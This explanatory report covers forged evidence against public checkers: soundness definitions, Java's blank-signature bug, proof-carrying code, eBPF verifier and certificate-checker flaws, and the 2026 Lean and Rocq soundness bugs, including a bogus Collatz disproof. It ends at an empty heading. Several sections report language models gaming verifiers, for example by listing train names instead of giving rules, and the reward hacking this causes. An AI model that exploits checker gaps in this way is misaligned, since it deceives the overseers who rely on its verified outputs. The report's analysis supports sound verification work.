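# Forging passing evidence against verifiers whose checking code is public

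## What a checker promises and how false evidence can pass it

A verifier, or checker, is a procedure that reads a claim and the evidence for it, then accepts or rejects the claim. The prover supplies the evidence and may be a person, a program or a trained AI model. The evidence may be a formal proof, a digital signature, the transcript of a computation, a written explanation, or an answer that a marking program compares with a key. Computer scientists have studied provers and checkers mathematically since the first papers on interactive proofs appeared in 1985. Companies that train language models now also use checkers to decide which outputs to reward.

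Forged evidence is evidence that a checker accepts even though the claim is false. Public checking code makes forgery easier, because a prover can search the code for weaknesses before submitting anything.

People rely on evidence because checking it can take far less work than finding it. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu factored RSA-260, a 260-digit challenge number, and broke a record that had stood since February 2020, according to PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026). John D. Cook's *New RSA number factored* (2026) prints both factors, and anyone with a computer can confirm the result with one multiplication. Not every task has this gap. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) contrasts a sudoku, which is slow to solve and trivial to check, with adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking the sum takes about as much work as computing it. Fact-checking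 an essay can take longer than writing it.

Programmers use quick checks to guard against their own bugs. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) describes certifying algorithms, programs that output a witness along with each result. For the greatest common divisor *g* of two numbers *a* and *b*, the witness is a pair of integers *s* and *t* with *g* = *s*·*a* + *t*·*b*. For 30 and 42, the answer is 6 and the witness is 3 and −2, since 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. The equation means that any number that divides both 30 and 42 must also divide 6, so no common divisor is larger than 6. The checker only needs to confirm the equation and that 6 divides both numbers, without searching for the divisor itself.

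### Completeness and soundness

Completeness is the property that true claims have evidence the checker accepts. Soundness is the property that false claims have no accepted evidence, or none that a prover can find except with negligible probability. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, define both for a checker *V* of answers to questions *x*:

- Completeness: some honest prover exists that, for every *x*, gets *V* to accept the correct answer with probability 1.
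- Soundness: for every prover, every *x* and every incorrect answer, *V* accepts with probability at most *s*, the soundness error.

Completeness requires only that one capable prover can convince the checker of a true claim, while soundness must hold against all provers, including those with unlimited computing power that have read the checker's specification. A rejection therefore does little to show that a claim is false, since the prover may have failed to produce good evidence. In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave language models 100 true claims to prove. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol convinced the checker of an average of 62 over three runs. In eight of the 40 cases that required several rounds of exchange, it found the right method but still failed.

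The soundness error is a probability because many checkers ask the prover random questions, called challenges. One classic protocol establishes that two networks of points and lines differ in structure. The checker secretly picks one network, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it picked. A powerful enough prover can always tell if the networks differ, but it can only guess if they are the same network under different labels, because the shuffled copy could equally have come from either. The chance of guessing right in *k* independent rounds is 2<sup>−*k*</sup>. Twenty-three rounds reduce this to about one in 8.4 million, the largest soundness error that Shu and colleagues allowed in their test cases.

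How hard forgery is depends on which of three strengths of soundness a checker has. *A Review of zk-SNARKs* (2022) defines perfect soundness to mean that no evidence for a false claim can pass, so even a prover with unlimited computing power cannot forge any. The network protocol comes close, with what *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) calls statistical soundness, which means that even an unlimited prover has only a small chance of getting a false claim accepted.

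Computational soundness is weaker because it allows accepted evidence for false claims to exist, as long as no prover can find it in a feasible amount of time. Cryptographers call a protocol with this guarantee an argument rather than a proof. In *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited*, Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi state one such condition, that it must be hard to find any pair of a false claim and a proof that the checker accepts. Designers accept the weaker guarantee because it allows more efficient protocols. Chen and colleagues built protocols for checking computations that consult an outside source, such as human judgement. Their statistically sound version needs more rounds as the computation gets deeper, while their computationally sound version needs only a constant number. However, computational soundness depends on cryptographic assumptions, and *State of the Art Report* (2023)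 notes that a prover with enough computing power can break them.

The weakest kind of soundness limits errors only on ordinary inputs. *On optimal heuristic randomized semidecision procedures* (2009) formalises it by fixing a probability distribution over false statements and requiring that the system seldom accept a statement drawn from it. An old test for prime numbers, which behaves this way, computes 2<sup>*N*−1</sup> and declares the odd number *N* prime if dividing the result by *N* leaves remainder 1. Only 21,853 of the 11.4 billion odd composite numbers below 25 billion pass, or about one in 520,000, so the test is very reliable for numbers picked at random. But a prover who chooses the number can choose 341, which passes although it equals 11 × 31.

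Benchmark accuracy is a guarantee of this weakest kind. In an example from Amit and colleagues, a student knows that a model scores 90% on algebra questions but cannot tell whether its answer to a particular question is right.

### A checker that accepts 1 × 97

A number is composite if it is the product of two whole numbers greater than 1. The natural certificate for the claim "91 is composite" is the pair 7 and 13. A correct checker confirms that their product is 91 and that both are greater than 1.

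Suppose the programmer leaves out the last step. The checker still accepts 7 × 13 for 91 and an honest certificate for every other composite number, so it remains complete, and a test suite of honest certificates would not reveal the error. It also accepts 1 × 97 as evidence that 97 is composite. The multiplication is correct, but 97 is prime. Every number equals 1 times itself, so the checker can now accept a claim that any number is composite, and its acceptance is no evidence that the claim is true.

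A reader can find this fault without an experiment by comparing the public code with the definition of "composite". The code omits the requirement that both factors exceed 1, and this omission shows both how to forge evidence and how to fix the checker. Rejecting only the factor 1 is not enough, because the checker would still accept (−1) × (−97) as evidence that 97 is composite. If the checker requires both factors to exceed 1, no pair passes for 97, and reading the code doesn't help a forger.

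Java shipped a signature checker with much the same fault. A signature in ECDSA, a common digital-signature scheme, consists of two numbers, and a checker must first confirm that neither is zero. Bruce Schneier's *Java Cryptography Implementation Mistake Allows Digital-Signature Forgeries* (2022) reports that Java's code omitted this step. When both numbers were zero, the remaining equation compared zero with zero, so Java accepted the blank signature for any message under any key. Feisty Duck's issue 88, *Two Zeros Bypass Java's ECDSA Signature Check*, traces the fault to Java 15, whose developers had replaced a C++ implementation with one written in Java. Oracle fixed it in April 2022. The researcher Neil Madden later pointed out that other values also passed the check.

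### Where the gap can lie

In the example, the gap was in the checker's code. It can also be in the specification, in the predictability of the challenges, in assumptions about the world, or between a learned score and the quality it stands for.

The specification is the formal statement the checker works on, and it may differ from what people meant. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave language models descriptions of trains and asked for a general rule that separates eastbound from westbound ones, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name. The checker's code worked correctly, but it accepted the lists because it tested only whether each train got the right label. A second test caught the lists by renaming the trains and checking the same output again, since only a real rule still works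 after the renaming. The same problem affects test suites that grade software and proof assistants, which check mathematical proofs step by step and will accept a flawless proof of a badly stated theorem.

Faults in the code matter most where the checker is large or has to interpret free-form text. For *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) wrote deliberately faulty checkers of the kind that score AI models in training, and measured the share of wrong answers that each accepted (its false-accept rate). One arithmetic checker took the first number in a response as the answer and accepted 100 of 120 wrong responses. Requiring an explicitly marked final answer cut that to 28, and a tighter numerical comparison cut it to zero. Because Ray planted the bugs, these rates show how much damage a short mistake can do, but not how common such mistakes are. The zero holds only for the cases Ray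 generated. Strictness can also make a checker less complete, because one that insists on a single format may reject correct answers in another.

The standard advice for avoiding such faults is to make the checker so simple that its correctness is easy to establish, or to verify it formally. *A proof system for graph (non)-isomorphism verification* (2021) repeats this advice from earlier work on certifying algorithms. The small kernel of a proof assistant is an example of the first approach. Both approaches leave a trusted computing base, which is the code and definitions that must be correct for the checker's acceptance to be reliable.

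A prover who can predict a checker's challenges can pass it with false evidence, even if the checker's code and specification are both correct. In the network protocol, a prover who knew in advance which network the checker would pick could pass every round with two identical networks, so Shu and colleagues keep the checker's random seed from the prover. Cryptographic proofs are the most exposed because many of them compute their challenges instead of drawing fresh ones. Any checker that inspects only a sample of a long transcript has a similar weakness.

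A checker's guarantee also depends on conditions that its code does not test. For example, on a machine that keeps only the last eight binary digits of a product, the repaired compositeness checker would compute 21 × 29 as 97, because the true product, 609, is 97 more than twice 256. It would then accept 21 and 29 as evidence that 97, a prime, is composite, even though both factors exceed 1 and the source code matches the definition. Proof-carrying code, which ships a program with a proof that it is safe, similarly depends on an accurate description of the machine. Robustness certificates for neural networks can depend on exact arithmetic that real hardware only approximates, and cryptographic arguments depend on certain problems remaining hard to solve.

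A learned checker is a trained model that scores evidence, such as a reward model or a language model acting as judge. It usually has no formal specification to compare its code with. Its score stands in for some quality, like helpfulness or sound reasoning, but can differ from that quality wherever the training data gave no guidance. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) ranks learned checkers below those that run code or rely on a physical experiment. It interprets the field's remedies, such as pooling many imperfect judges, as a concession that any single learned check is open to attack.

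### Mistakes, forgeries and rewarded passes

Certifying algorithms were designed for provers that make honest mistakes. As *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) observes, an error then goes unnoticed only if the program produces a wrong output and the checker also misses the invalid certificate. If the two faults are unrelated, their probabilities multiply, so even a mediocre checker is useful. For example, if a program errs once in a thousand runs and its checker misses one bad certificate in a thousand, a wrong result gets through about once in a million runs.

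That calculation assumes independence, which a deliberate forger removes. The forger looks for a fault in the checker first and then builds a certificate to fit it, so a fault that accidents would almost never trigger can be triggered every time. For example, Java's signature checker would hardly ever have received a blank signature by chance.

A trained system can also learn to produce false evidence that passes a checker, without any intention to deceive. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model produces many outputs, a checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more frequent. If a false answer passes, training reinforces it just as it would a true one. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) defines the result, reward hacking, as a rise in the trained reward while the true objective falls. Wei argues that AI is easiest to train on tasks that are easy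 to verify. If so, this training pressure is strongest on tasks with automatic checkers that are easy to run.

Helff and colleagues tested whether the checker itself causes the behaviour by training two models that differed only in the checker that supplied the reward. The model rewarded by the label-matching checker increasingly produced answers that failed once the trains were renamed, while the model rewarded under the renaming test produced almost no such answers. In finished models, these shortcuts became more common with more computation. GPT-5-mini produced 0 at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. All of these results come from a single family of logic puzzles, but the training comparison is good evidence that the checker causes the behaviour in those puzzles.

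Such a system does not need the checker's code. In Ray's experiments, a search given only accept or reject verdicts found a passing wrong answer to an arithmetic task within two queries in 94 of 100 trials, and within four queries in all of them. The search drew from a fixed pool of candidate answers, which made it easier than a search without one. When Ray let a simple optimiser keep and vary whatever scored well, the average reward reached 0.967, but only 15.4% of the answers satisfied the stricter checker.

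From here on, this report makes the harsher assumption that the prover can read the checker and try inputs against a copy of it. Cryptographers have long designed under the same assumption, known as Kerckhoffs's principle. The prover still cannot predict fresh random challenges or tamper with the checker that gives the verdict, which Amit and colleagues place in "a trustworthy environment". But with a private copy, a forger can fail any number of times unseen and submit only what passes. These attempts cannot succeed if soundness is perfect, and they should take impractically long to succeed if it is computational. Where errors are merely rare, however, each attempt is another chance to find one.

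## Proof-carrying code and the parts its user must trust

Operating-system designers face such forgers whenever they let applications install code in the kernel, the core of the system, which can read and write all the machine's memory. This kernel is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant. Accepting one unsafe program can give an attacker control of the whole machine. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed that whoever supplies the code should also supply a formal proof that it is safe, a combination they called proof-carrying code.

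### From a safety policy to a checked proof

The scheme works in four steps:

1. The host, for example an operating-system kernel, publishes a safety policy. The policy consists of a program called the verification-condition generator, a set of axioms and proof rules, and a precondition that describes the registers and memory at the moment the host starts the code.
2. The producer writes machine code and runs the generator on it. The output is the verification condition, a formula whose truth guarantees that the code never breaks the policy. The producer proves the formula and ships the proof with the code.
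3. The host runs the generator on the code it received, so it derives the formula itself and does not rely on the producer's copy.
4. The host checks that the proof establishes this formula. If it does, the host runs the code at full speed, with no further safety checks during execution.

Necula and Lee illustrate this with a kernel that keeps two words of memory for each process, a tag and a data word. A process may read both words, but it may change the data word only if the tag is not zero. When the kernel starts the process's code, one register holds the tag's address, *a*, and the data word is 8 bytes after it. The producer supplies seven instructions that add 1 to the data word if the tag is not zero.

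The generator works backwards from the last instruction. Each load adds the requirement that its address be readable, and each store adds the requirement that its address be writable. For this program the result is that, in every starting state that satisfies the precondition:

- *a* + 8 is readable;
- (*a* + 8) − 8 is readable;
- if the word at (*a* + 8) − 8 is not zero, *a* + 8 is writable.

The precondition guarantees that *a* and *a* + 8 are readable, and that *a* + 8 is writable if the tag is not zero, so the proof only has to show that (*a* + 8) − 8 equals *a*. Because sums on a 64-bit machine wrap around at 2<sup>64</sup>, the proof rule for this applies only if *a* is a valid register value, which the precondition also guarantees. The host checked the proof in 1.4 milliseconds, using a checker about five pages of C long.

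Someone might alter the package on its way to the host. If the new code writes to another process's entry, the generator produces a different formula, which the old proof doesn't prove. If the attacker changes the proof, the host rejects it unless it is still a valid proof of the correct formula, in which case the change does no damage. The attacker could also make the program add 2 instead of 1. The formula doesn't include the value the program stores, so it stays the same and the old proof passes, but the altered program still obeys the policy. Necula and Lee conclude that any tampering is "either detected or harmless". A digital signature doesn't give this assurance, because it only identifies who supplied the code, and the supplier may have signed an unsafe program.

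### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee tried the scheme on packet filters, small programs that inspect incoming network packets to determine which ones an application should receive. Their policy let a filter read only the packet and 16 bytes of scratch memory, and write only to the scratch memory. It also banned backward jumps, so no filter could loop forever. They wrote four filters by hand in assembly language for the DEC Alpha processor.

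| Packets accepted | Instructions | Code with proof (bytes) | Checking time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

On 200,000 recorded packets, the filters ran about ten times as fast as equivalent filters run by the Berkeley Packet Filter, the standard interpreter, which checks every memory access at run time. They ran about 25% faster than code with inserted run-time checks. The TCP filter made up for the time spent checking its proof after 1,200 packets compared with the interpreter, and after 28,000 compared with the inserted checks. The network usually carried about 1,000 packets a second, so 28,000 packets took about 28 seconds.

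These programs were easy to prove safe because they had no loops. For a 39-instruction checksum routine with a loop, Necula and Lee had to write by hand the loop invariant, a statement that holds on every pass. The experiment measured overhead and speed, and nobody tried to forge a proof.

### Removing the generator from the trusted code

The host derives the formula itself so that a producer cannot substitute an easier one, but both use the same generator. Suppose the generator's programmer forgot to require that the address be readable for one kind of load instruction. Producer and host would then derive the same defective formula, and the checker would correctly accept the producer's valid proof of it. The code could still use that instruction to read any address.

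The generator therefore belongs to the trusted computing base, along with the axioms, the checker and any rules built into the logic. In *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, Appel (2001) reports that the generator in Cedilla Systems' implementation has 23,000 lines of C, and calls a machine-checked proof of its correctness a "daunting task". Necula's 1997 version also relied on typing rules, such as the rule that a pointer to a pair leads to two words of the stated types. The designers of such systems proved their rules sound on paper, but no machine checked those proofs.

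Foundational proof-carrying code, which Appel developed with Amy Felty, does not use the generator or the built-in typing rules. The host describes the processor directly in higher-order logic, as a relation between each machine state and the next. The safety policy is part of that description. In Appel's example, a program may read only addresses from 0 to 999, so the definition of a load instruction requires its address *x* to satisfy 0 ≤ *x* < 1000. A real processor would carry out a load from address 1000, but in the model, a state in which that load is the next instruction has no next state. A program is safe if every state it can reach has a next state.

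The producer must prove this statement about the program itself, written as a list of the numbers that encode its instructions, so no separate software has to turn the code into a formula. A producer who wants to reason with types must prove the typing rules as lemmas within the same logic. An instruction missing from the host's description also has no next state, so the omission can make the host reject safe programs but not accept unsafe ones.

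*A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) describes a checker of this kind for the Sparc processor, with 2,668 lines of trusted code. The C program that reads and checks proofs accounts for only 803 of those lines. The other 1,865 specify the logic, the processor and the safety policy, and an error there can be as harmful as a bug in the C code. The small checker also requires large proofs. A sample set of lemmas about Sparc programs had 4.2 million nodes and took more than nine seconds to check.

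To show why size matters, Appel and colleagues cite a rate of one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines in the first web browsers that ran Java. At that rate, a 23,000-line generator would contain seven or eight such bugs, and a 2,668-line system would contain about 0.9. These figures are only illustrative, because the rate is an average for early browsers, which had a different purpose and different authors, and it counts only the bugs that people found. Most lines in the 2,668-line system are also logical definitions rather than program code, and some bugs in a generator would only make it reject safe code, not accept a false proof.

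Robert Pollack argued in 1996 that a bug in the underlying platform, such as the compiler, was unlikely to make a checker accept a wrong proof. Appel and colleagues reply that this argument doesn't hold against an adversary, who can study the compiler as well as the checker. They avoided library functions for this reason, and kept the compiled checker to about 3,900 machine instructions so that a patient person could compare it with the source.

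### What the proof leaves open

In *The Weird Machines in Proof-Carrying Code*, Vanegue (2014) objects that one proof can fit several programs, a problem he calls proof aliasing. The program that adds 2 instead of 1 is a simple case. A valid proof therefore does not guarantee that the program does what its author intended and nothing else. Vanegue describes an ideal system in which each proof fits exactly one program, but it would be impractical because even a harmless optimisation would require a new proof. He recommends combining proofs with cryptographic signatures, which can show that nobody has replaced the code.

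This objection doesn't describe forged evidence, because the host accepts the claim that the code obeys the policy, and that claim is true of both programs. Necula and Lee had already pointed out that altered code could pass if it was still safe. They promised safety relative to a published policy, so a host that also cares what the code computes must add that requirement to the policy or establish it another way.

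Vanegue's point about machine models is more serious for the original guarantee. A proof is about an abstract machine, and an attacker may be able to exploit behaviour of the real machine that the abstract one omits. Necula and Lee deliberately left out the processor's pipeline, cache, timing and interrupts, which they considered irrelevant to their memory policy, so code could satisfy the policy and still leak information through the time it takes to run. Foundational proof-carrying code has the same weakness, although Vanegue considers it more resistant because its rules also state which parts of the machine an instruction leaves unchanged. His argument is theoretical, and he left a full definition and an illustrative attack to later work.

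### The Linux eBPF verifier

Linux now lets users load small programs into its kernel through eBPF, a successor to the Berkeley Packet Filter that companies use for networking, monitoring and security. These programs normally arrive without a proof, so a part of the kernel called the eBPF verifier must establish through its own analysis that each one is safe. It follows the possible paths through the program and tracks which values each register could hold. If a register holds a number from 5 to 15 and the program takes a branch for values above 10, the verifier narrows the range to 11 to 15.

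The host therefore has to trust the whole analysis. Sun and Su write in *Approximation Enforced Execution of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions* that its complexity and frequent updates keep introducing soundness bugs, despite substantial testing and verification. The developer Daniel Xu counted at least 73 bug fixes to the verifier's main file between kernel versions 6.3 and 6.13, according to the Linux news site LWN, though not all of these concerned soundness. Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues spent four years applying automated proof techniques to the part that tracks values. They found operations that were unsound in isolation and gave correct results only because a later, shared step corrected their output.

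Researchers have since proved the verifier's arithmetic and branch operations sound for versions up to Linux 7.1-rc1, a 2026 test release. But Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte explain in *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) that these proofs assume at least one real value fits the verifier's description of each register. That assumption can fail on a branch that can never run. For more than three years the verifier produced contradictory ranges on such branches, kept analysing them and sometimes rejected safe programs as a result, a failure of completeness rather than soundness. It once refused valid programs from the networking software Cilium after a restart, which cut off connectivity for an entire cluster of machines. Vishwanathan and colleagues fixed the fault with a check that detects the contradiction and drops the branch. The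 check increases running time by 1.48% on average.

Even a flawless analysis would not cover everything an eBPF program can do. *Kernel extension verification is untenable* (2023) warns that developers keep adding helper functions, which let programs call unsafe kernel code and so bypass the verifier's guarantees. *Heimdall* (2026) documents nine classes of bugs in programs that the verifier accepts. The worst exposed about 4 kilobytes of kernel memory to ordinary applications. Developers have fixed eight of the nine.

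### Proofs that the Linux kernel checks

*Prove It to the Kernel* (Hao Sun and Zhendong Su, 2025) brought proofs back to keep the verifier from rejecting safe programs. One such program writes two blocks of data into an 800-byte buffer. The first block takes up *n* bytes, so the second starts at position *n* and can be at most 800 − *n* bytes long. The starting position and maximum length always add up to 800, but the verifier tracks each separately as a number between 0 and 800. It therefore calculates that the second block could end at byte 1,600 and rejects the program.

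Under the new scheme, the kernel pauses at this point and generates a formula stating that the program reaches the write and that the write goes out of bounds. A solver outside the kernel looks for a proof that no values make the formula true. The kernel checks the proof and, if it is valid, continues its analysis with the better bound. Sun (2025), in the kernel patch description *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, reports that the method verified 403 of 512 programs that Linux had previously rejected. The host doesn't need to trust the solver, which has more than 500,000 lines of code. The host must trust the proof checker, which adds about 5,000 lines, and the old verifier, which still handles everything else and now also generates the formulas.

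Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, found 13 bugs in that proof checker when they tried to describe it formally. The checker accepted some steps without checking them. Some of its algebraic rules were correct for ordinary integers but not for machine integers, which wrap around. Other bugs caused memory errors or left out checks on the kinds of objects a rule could handle. Cai and colleagues forged refutation certificates for satisfiable formulas, and a Linux kernel with the original checker accepted them. An attacker could use such a certificate to get an unsafe program past a safety check.

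Tests with honest proofs were unlikely to expose these faults. The checker did not verify 7.2% of the proof steps in the programs that Sun and Su had used for their evaluation. The solver was not designed to put false statements in those steps, so the results looked right. Cai and colleagues discovered one faulty rule about products when they could not prove it correct. The repaired rule also requires enough binary digits to hold the full product.

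Their replacement, Keel, has a machine-checked proof that it accepts a certificate only if the formula has no solution. Another proof connects this result to the C code that runs in the kernel. Keel rejected the forged certificates and gave the same result as the old checker on all 1,588 program files in a public collection, loading 1,226 and rejecting 362. It was 1.3 times as fast in total. The host must still trust the verifier that writes the formula, the description of machine arithmetic and of the kernel's functions, the tool that prints the C code, and the compiler. If the verifier writes the wrong formula, Keel will check a proof of the wrong claim, which is the problem Appel warned of with the generator.

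Martin Fink and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich want to move more of the analysis out of the kernel. *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026), a proposal for the Linux Plumbers Conference in October 2026, describes a prototype that handles a subset of eBPF programs. An outside program supplies the loop invariants and other facts, and the kernel only confirms them. Fink names the shared safety policy as a central design problem because it must cover every instruction, helper function and kernel resource, and must change as Linux changes.

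### Proofs for code that AI systems write

Keel is also an example of code written with AI help that comes with a proof. Its developers used Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 4 Argon to help write the checker, and therefore the C code that runs in the kernel, as well as the proofs about it. The humans chose the design and the theorems. The two proofs that connect the C code to its specification and bound its resource use come to 65,261 lines, but nobody has to trust the AI tools, because the proof assistant Lean checks every step. Necula and Lee's code producers likewise did not have to be trusted. The guarantee depends on Lean's soundness and on whether the theorems state what the developers meant.

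Writing such proofs has long been the laborious part of verifying operating systems. In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, He, Li and colleagues combine language models with automated search to produce them. If this makes proofs less laborious to write, more AI-written code could carry one, and reviewers could check the specification instead of every line of the program. Keel's developers still had to decide what "safe" meant for a checker inside the kernel. They required correct verdicts, no memory errors, and time and memory use that grow only in proportion to the input, so that a hostile certificate cannot tie up the machine.

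## Soundness bugs in proof assistants

The proofs about Keel are only as reliable as Lean, the program that checked them. Lean is a proof assistant, like Isabelle, HOL Light and Rocq (formerly Coq). During 2026, researchers, usually with the help of AI models, found ways to make Rocq and Lean accept false statements. Lean's developers fixed its bugs quickly, but a false proof had already passed both the official checker and an independent one.

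### From source text to a checked proof

A Lean user states a theorem and writes a proof, often as a list of commands called tactics, such as "simplify" or "argue by induction". A large program called the elaborator runs the tactics, fills in the details the user left out and produces a proof term, which is a complete proof in Lean's formal logic. The kernel, a smaller program, then checks the term. If a bug in the elaborator or a tactic produces a wrong term, the kernel should reject it, so the bug should not let a false theorem through.

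Lean's logic treats each statement as a type, like "number" or "text" in a programming language, and a proof of the statement as an expression of that type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A and B, then B and A" is a function that takes such a pair and swaps its two parts. The kernel works out the function's type and accepts the proof if that type matches the statement. A function that returned the pair unswapped would have the type "if A and B, then A and B", so the kernel would reject it.

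The statement called False is a type with no members, so it has no correct proof. If a bug makes the kernel accept one, a forger can use it to prove any theorem and also its negation, because anything follows from a contradiction. For example, if both P and not-P have been proved, "P or Q" follows from P for any statement Q, and not-P rules out P, so Q must hold. The kernel's acceptance is then worthless as evidence, like that of the checker that accepted 1 × 97.

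### Faults in the kernel, around it and in the logic

A kernel bug is a failure to reject a step that the logic forbids. Developers keep kernels small to limit such bugs, but Lean's has grown. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that nobody found a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel during its release history. Lean 4's developers added features to the kernel, mainly for speed, including fast arithmetic on large numbers and nested inductive types, and these additions introduced some soundness bugs.

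Code outside the kernel can also undermine a proof. Lean lets users write metaprograms, which run during elaboration in the same process as the kernel, so a malicious one can interfere with the kernel's memory. Some proofs also rely on the output of compiled code. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits found a fault of this kind while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that Lean had a logical definition of a function that extracts pieces of text, and a compiled version that was supposed to match it. For one extreme input, the definition gave an empty text and the compiled version gave the whole original. Together, the two results imply that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and Trail of Bits used this contradiction to derive Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

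The kernel worked correctly in that case. The proof relied on an extra axiom stating that the compiled result is right, and Lean's command for listing a theorem's axioms showed that axiom. The developers merged a fix for the underlying memory fault about three hours after the report and removed the remaining disagreement within five days.

A fault in the logic itself would be worse than a kernel bug, because every checker that correctly followed the rules would accept a proof of False. The main evidence against such a fault comes from translations into set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, cites 1997 work by Benjamin Werner, who translated standard set theory into a logic like Lean's and a version of that logic back into set theory with some extra axioms about very large sets. In 2019 Mario Carneiro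 proved that a contradiction in the logic of Lean 3 would imply one in a similarly extended set theory. His proof does not directly cover Lean 4, because of nested inductive types and another rule that Lean 4 added.

### The bugs of 2026

Developers built proof assistants mainly to catch honest mistakes. In *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (2022), Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, imagined a contractor who hides a flawed verification by tampering with how the system displays formulas. He wrote that hardening a proof assistant against such people "smacks of paranoia". In 2026, AI models made it much easier to look for the weaknesses a dishonest author would need.

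*In search of falsehood* (March 2026) describes the first large search for soundness bugs. Tristan Stérin gave Claude Opus 4.6 tips from experts and had it look for proofs of False. It found seven in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. The Lean result turned out to be weak evidence of soundness, since people using newer models found several bugs in that kernel within five months.

Patrick Hulin found one soundness bug in Lean with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers released a fix on 22 July. Lean's release notes for version 4.32.1 (2026) explain that exploiting the bug requires a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted, so the bug gave attackers no new opportunity. Another fix, released on 28 July, was more urgent because that bug let a false proof pass even when a user exported it and checked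 it in a separate process.

Lean's notes for version 4.33.0 (2026), released on 10 August, list twelve changes related to the kernel. Five fixed soundness bugs, including the two from July, and two of the five affected exported proofs. Most of the others made the kernel stricter as a precaution. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped by searching the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity.

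Lean's notes for version 4.33.1, released on 21 August 2026, describe two more soundness bugs in the kernel. One was in the test for whether a type is a proposition. Lean treats all proofs of the same proposition as equal, so the kernel must restrict what anyone can extract from a proof. Otherwise someone could extract 0 from one proof that "a number exists" and 1 from another, and conclude that 0 equals 1. For certain terms, the kernel should have reported an error, but it returned "not a proposition" and skipped the restriction. The developers then found a second copy of the faulty test in another file.

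The other bug was in how the kernel recorded which expressions it had found equal. If it had matched A with B and B with C, it treated A and C as equal without comparing them. Its direct comparison sometimes misses a true equality, so the result for A and C could depend on which comparisons it had made earlier. An OpenAI agent wrote two different proofs of False that exploited this inconsistency. The kernel now records only the exact pairs it has compared.

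| Date of fix | Fault | Location | Result with the independent checker nanoda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Missing check for stray variables in one kind of definition | Kernel | Not relevant, because the trick needs Lean's own process |
| 28 July | Unchecked argument in a nested type | Kernel | A week-old copy accepted the false proof because of a different bug |
| 10 August | Failure to recognise some propositions | Kernel | Rejected |
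| 21 August | Wrong answer about whether a type is a proposition | Kernel | Accepted |
| 21 August | Equality answers that depended on earlier questions | Kernel | Rejected |
| 21 August | Overflow of a counter used to manage memory | Lean's runtime | Not affected |

These figures come from a few weeks of intense searching, so they do not show how many bugs remain. They are also weak evidence of how often false theorems were accepted before, since most of the bugs required deliberately malformed input that Lean's own elaborator would never produce.

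### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a number if it is even, and multiplies it by three and adds one if it is odd. The conjecture is that repeating this procedure eventually leads to 1 from any positive whole number. Extensive tests have found no exception.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with AI assistance. It contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The official kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old copy of nanoda, a separate Lean proof checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of False and reported it. The developers had a fix one hour later, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's original creator.

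The missing check concerned nested inductive types. A user defines an inductive type by listing the ways to build its members. A family tree, for example, might consist of a name and a list of smaller family trees. This type is nested because it contains itself inside another type, the list. To process it, the kernel generates an auxiliary type that stands in for "list of family trees". Some types have a phantom parameter, one that their contents never mention. The kernel dropped phantom parameters when it generated the auxiliary type, so it never checked what the user had supplied for them. It could therefore accept an expression that broke the rules, which could lead to a proof of False.

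Nanoda did check that position, but it had its own bug in handling projections, which are expressions that take one field out of a record. Each projection names the type of record it applies to, and nanoda did not verify the name. Kumar's proof put a projection with the wrong type name in the position that the official kernel ignored, so both the official kernel and the old version of nanoda accepted it. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and the fix came out a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof.

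Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean at the organisation that develops it, suggested that both discoveries came when they did because models had just become strong enough to find such bugs.

Reviewers could tell that the proof was not genuine by reading its source. The elaborator rejects the bad expression when the declaration is written as normal source text, so the repository used a metaprogram to bypass the elaborator and send the declaration straight to the kernel. A proof about whole numbers has no ordinary reason to do this. Claude also identified the trick when it reviewed the repository. Kumar had not tried very hard to hide it, and publicised the proof around the launch of a company that uses Candle, a verified proof checker that Kumar helped to write.

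Some people proposed restricting metaprograms so that nobody could send such declarations to the kernel. De Moura rejected this because an attacker can also bypass the elaborator by writing Lean's compiled files directly or altering memory. The kernel must therefore reject bad declarations wherever they come from.

### What a second checker adds

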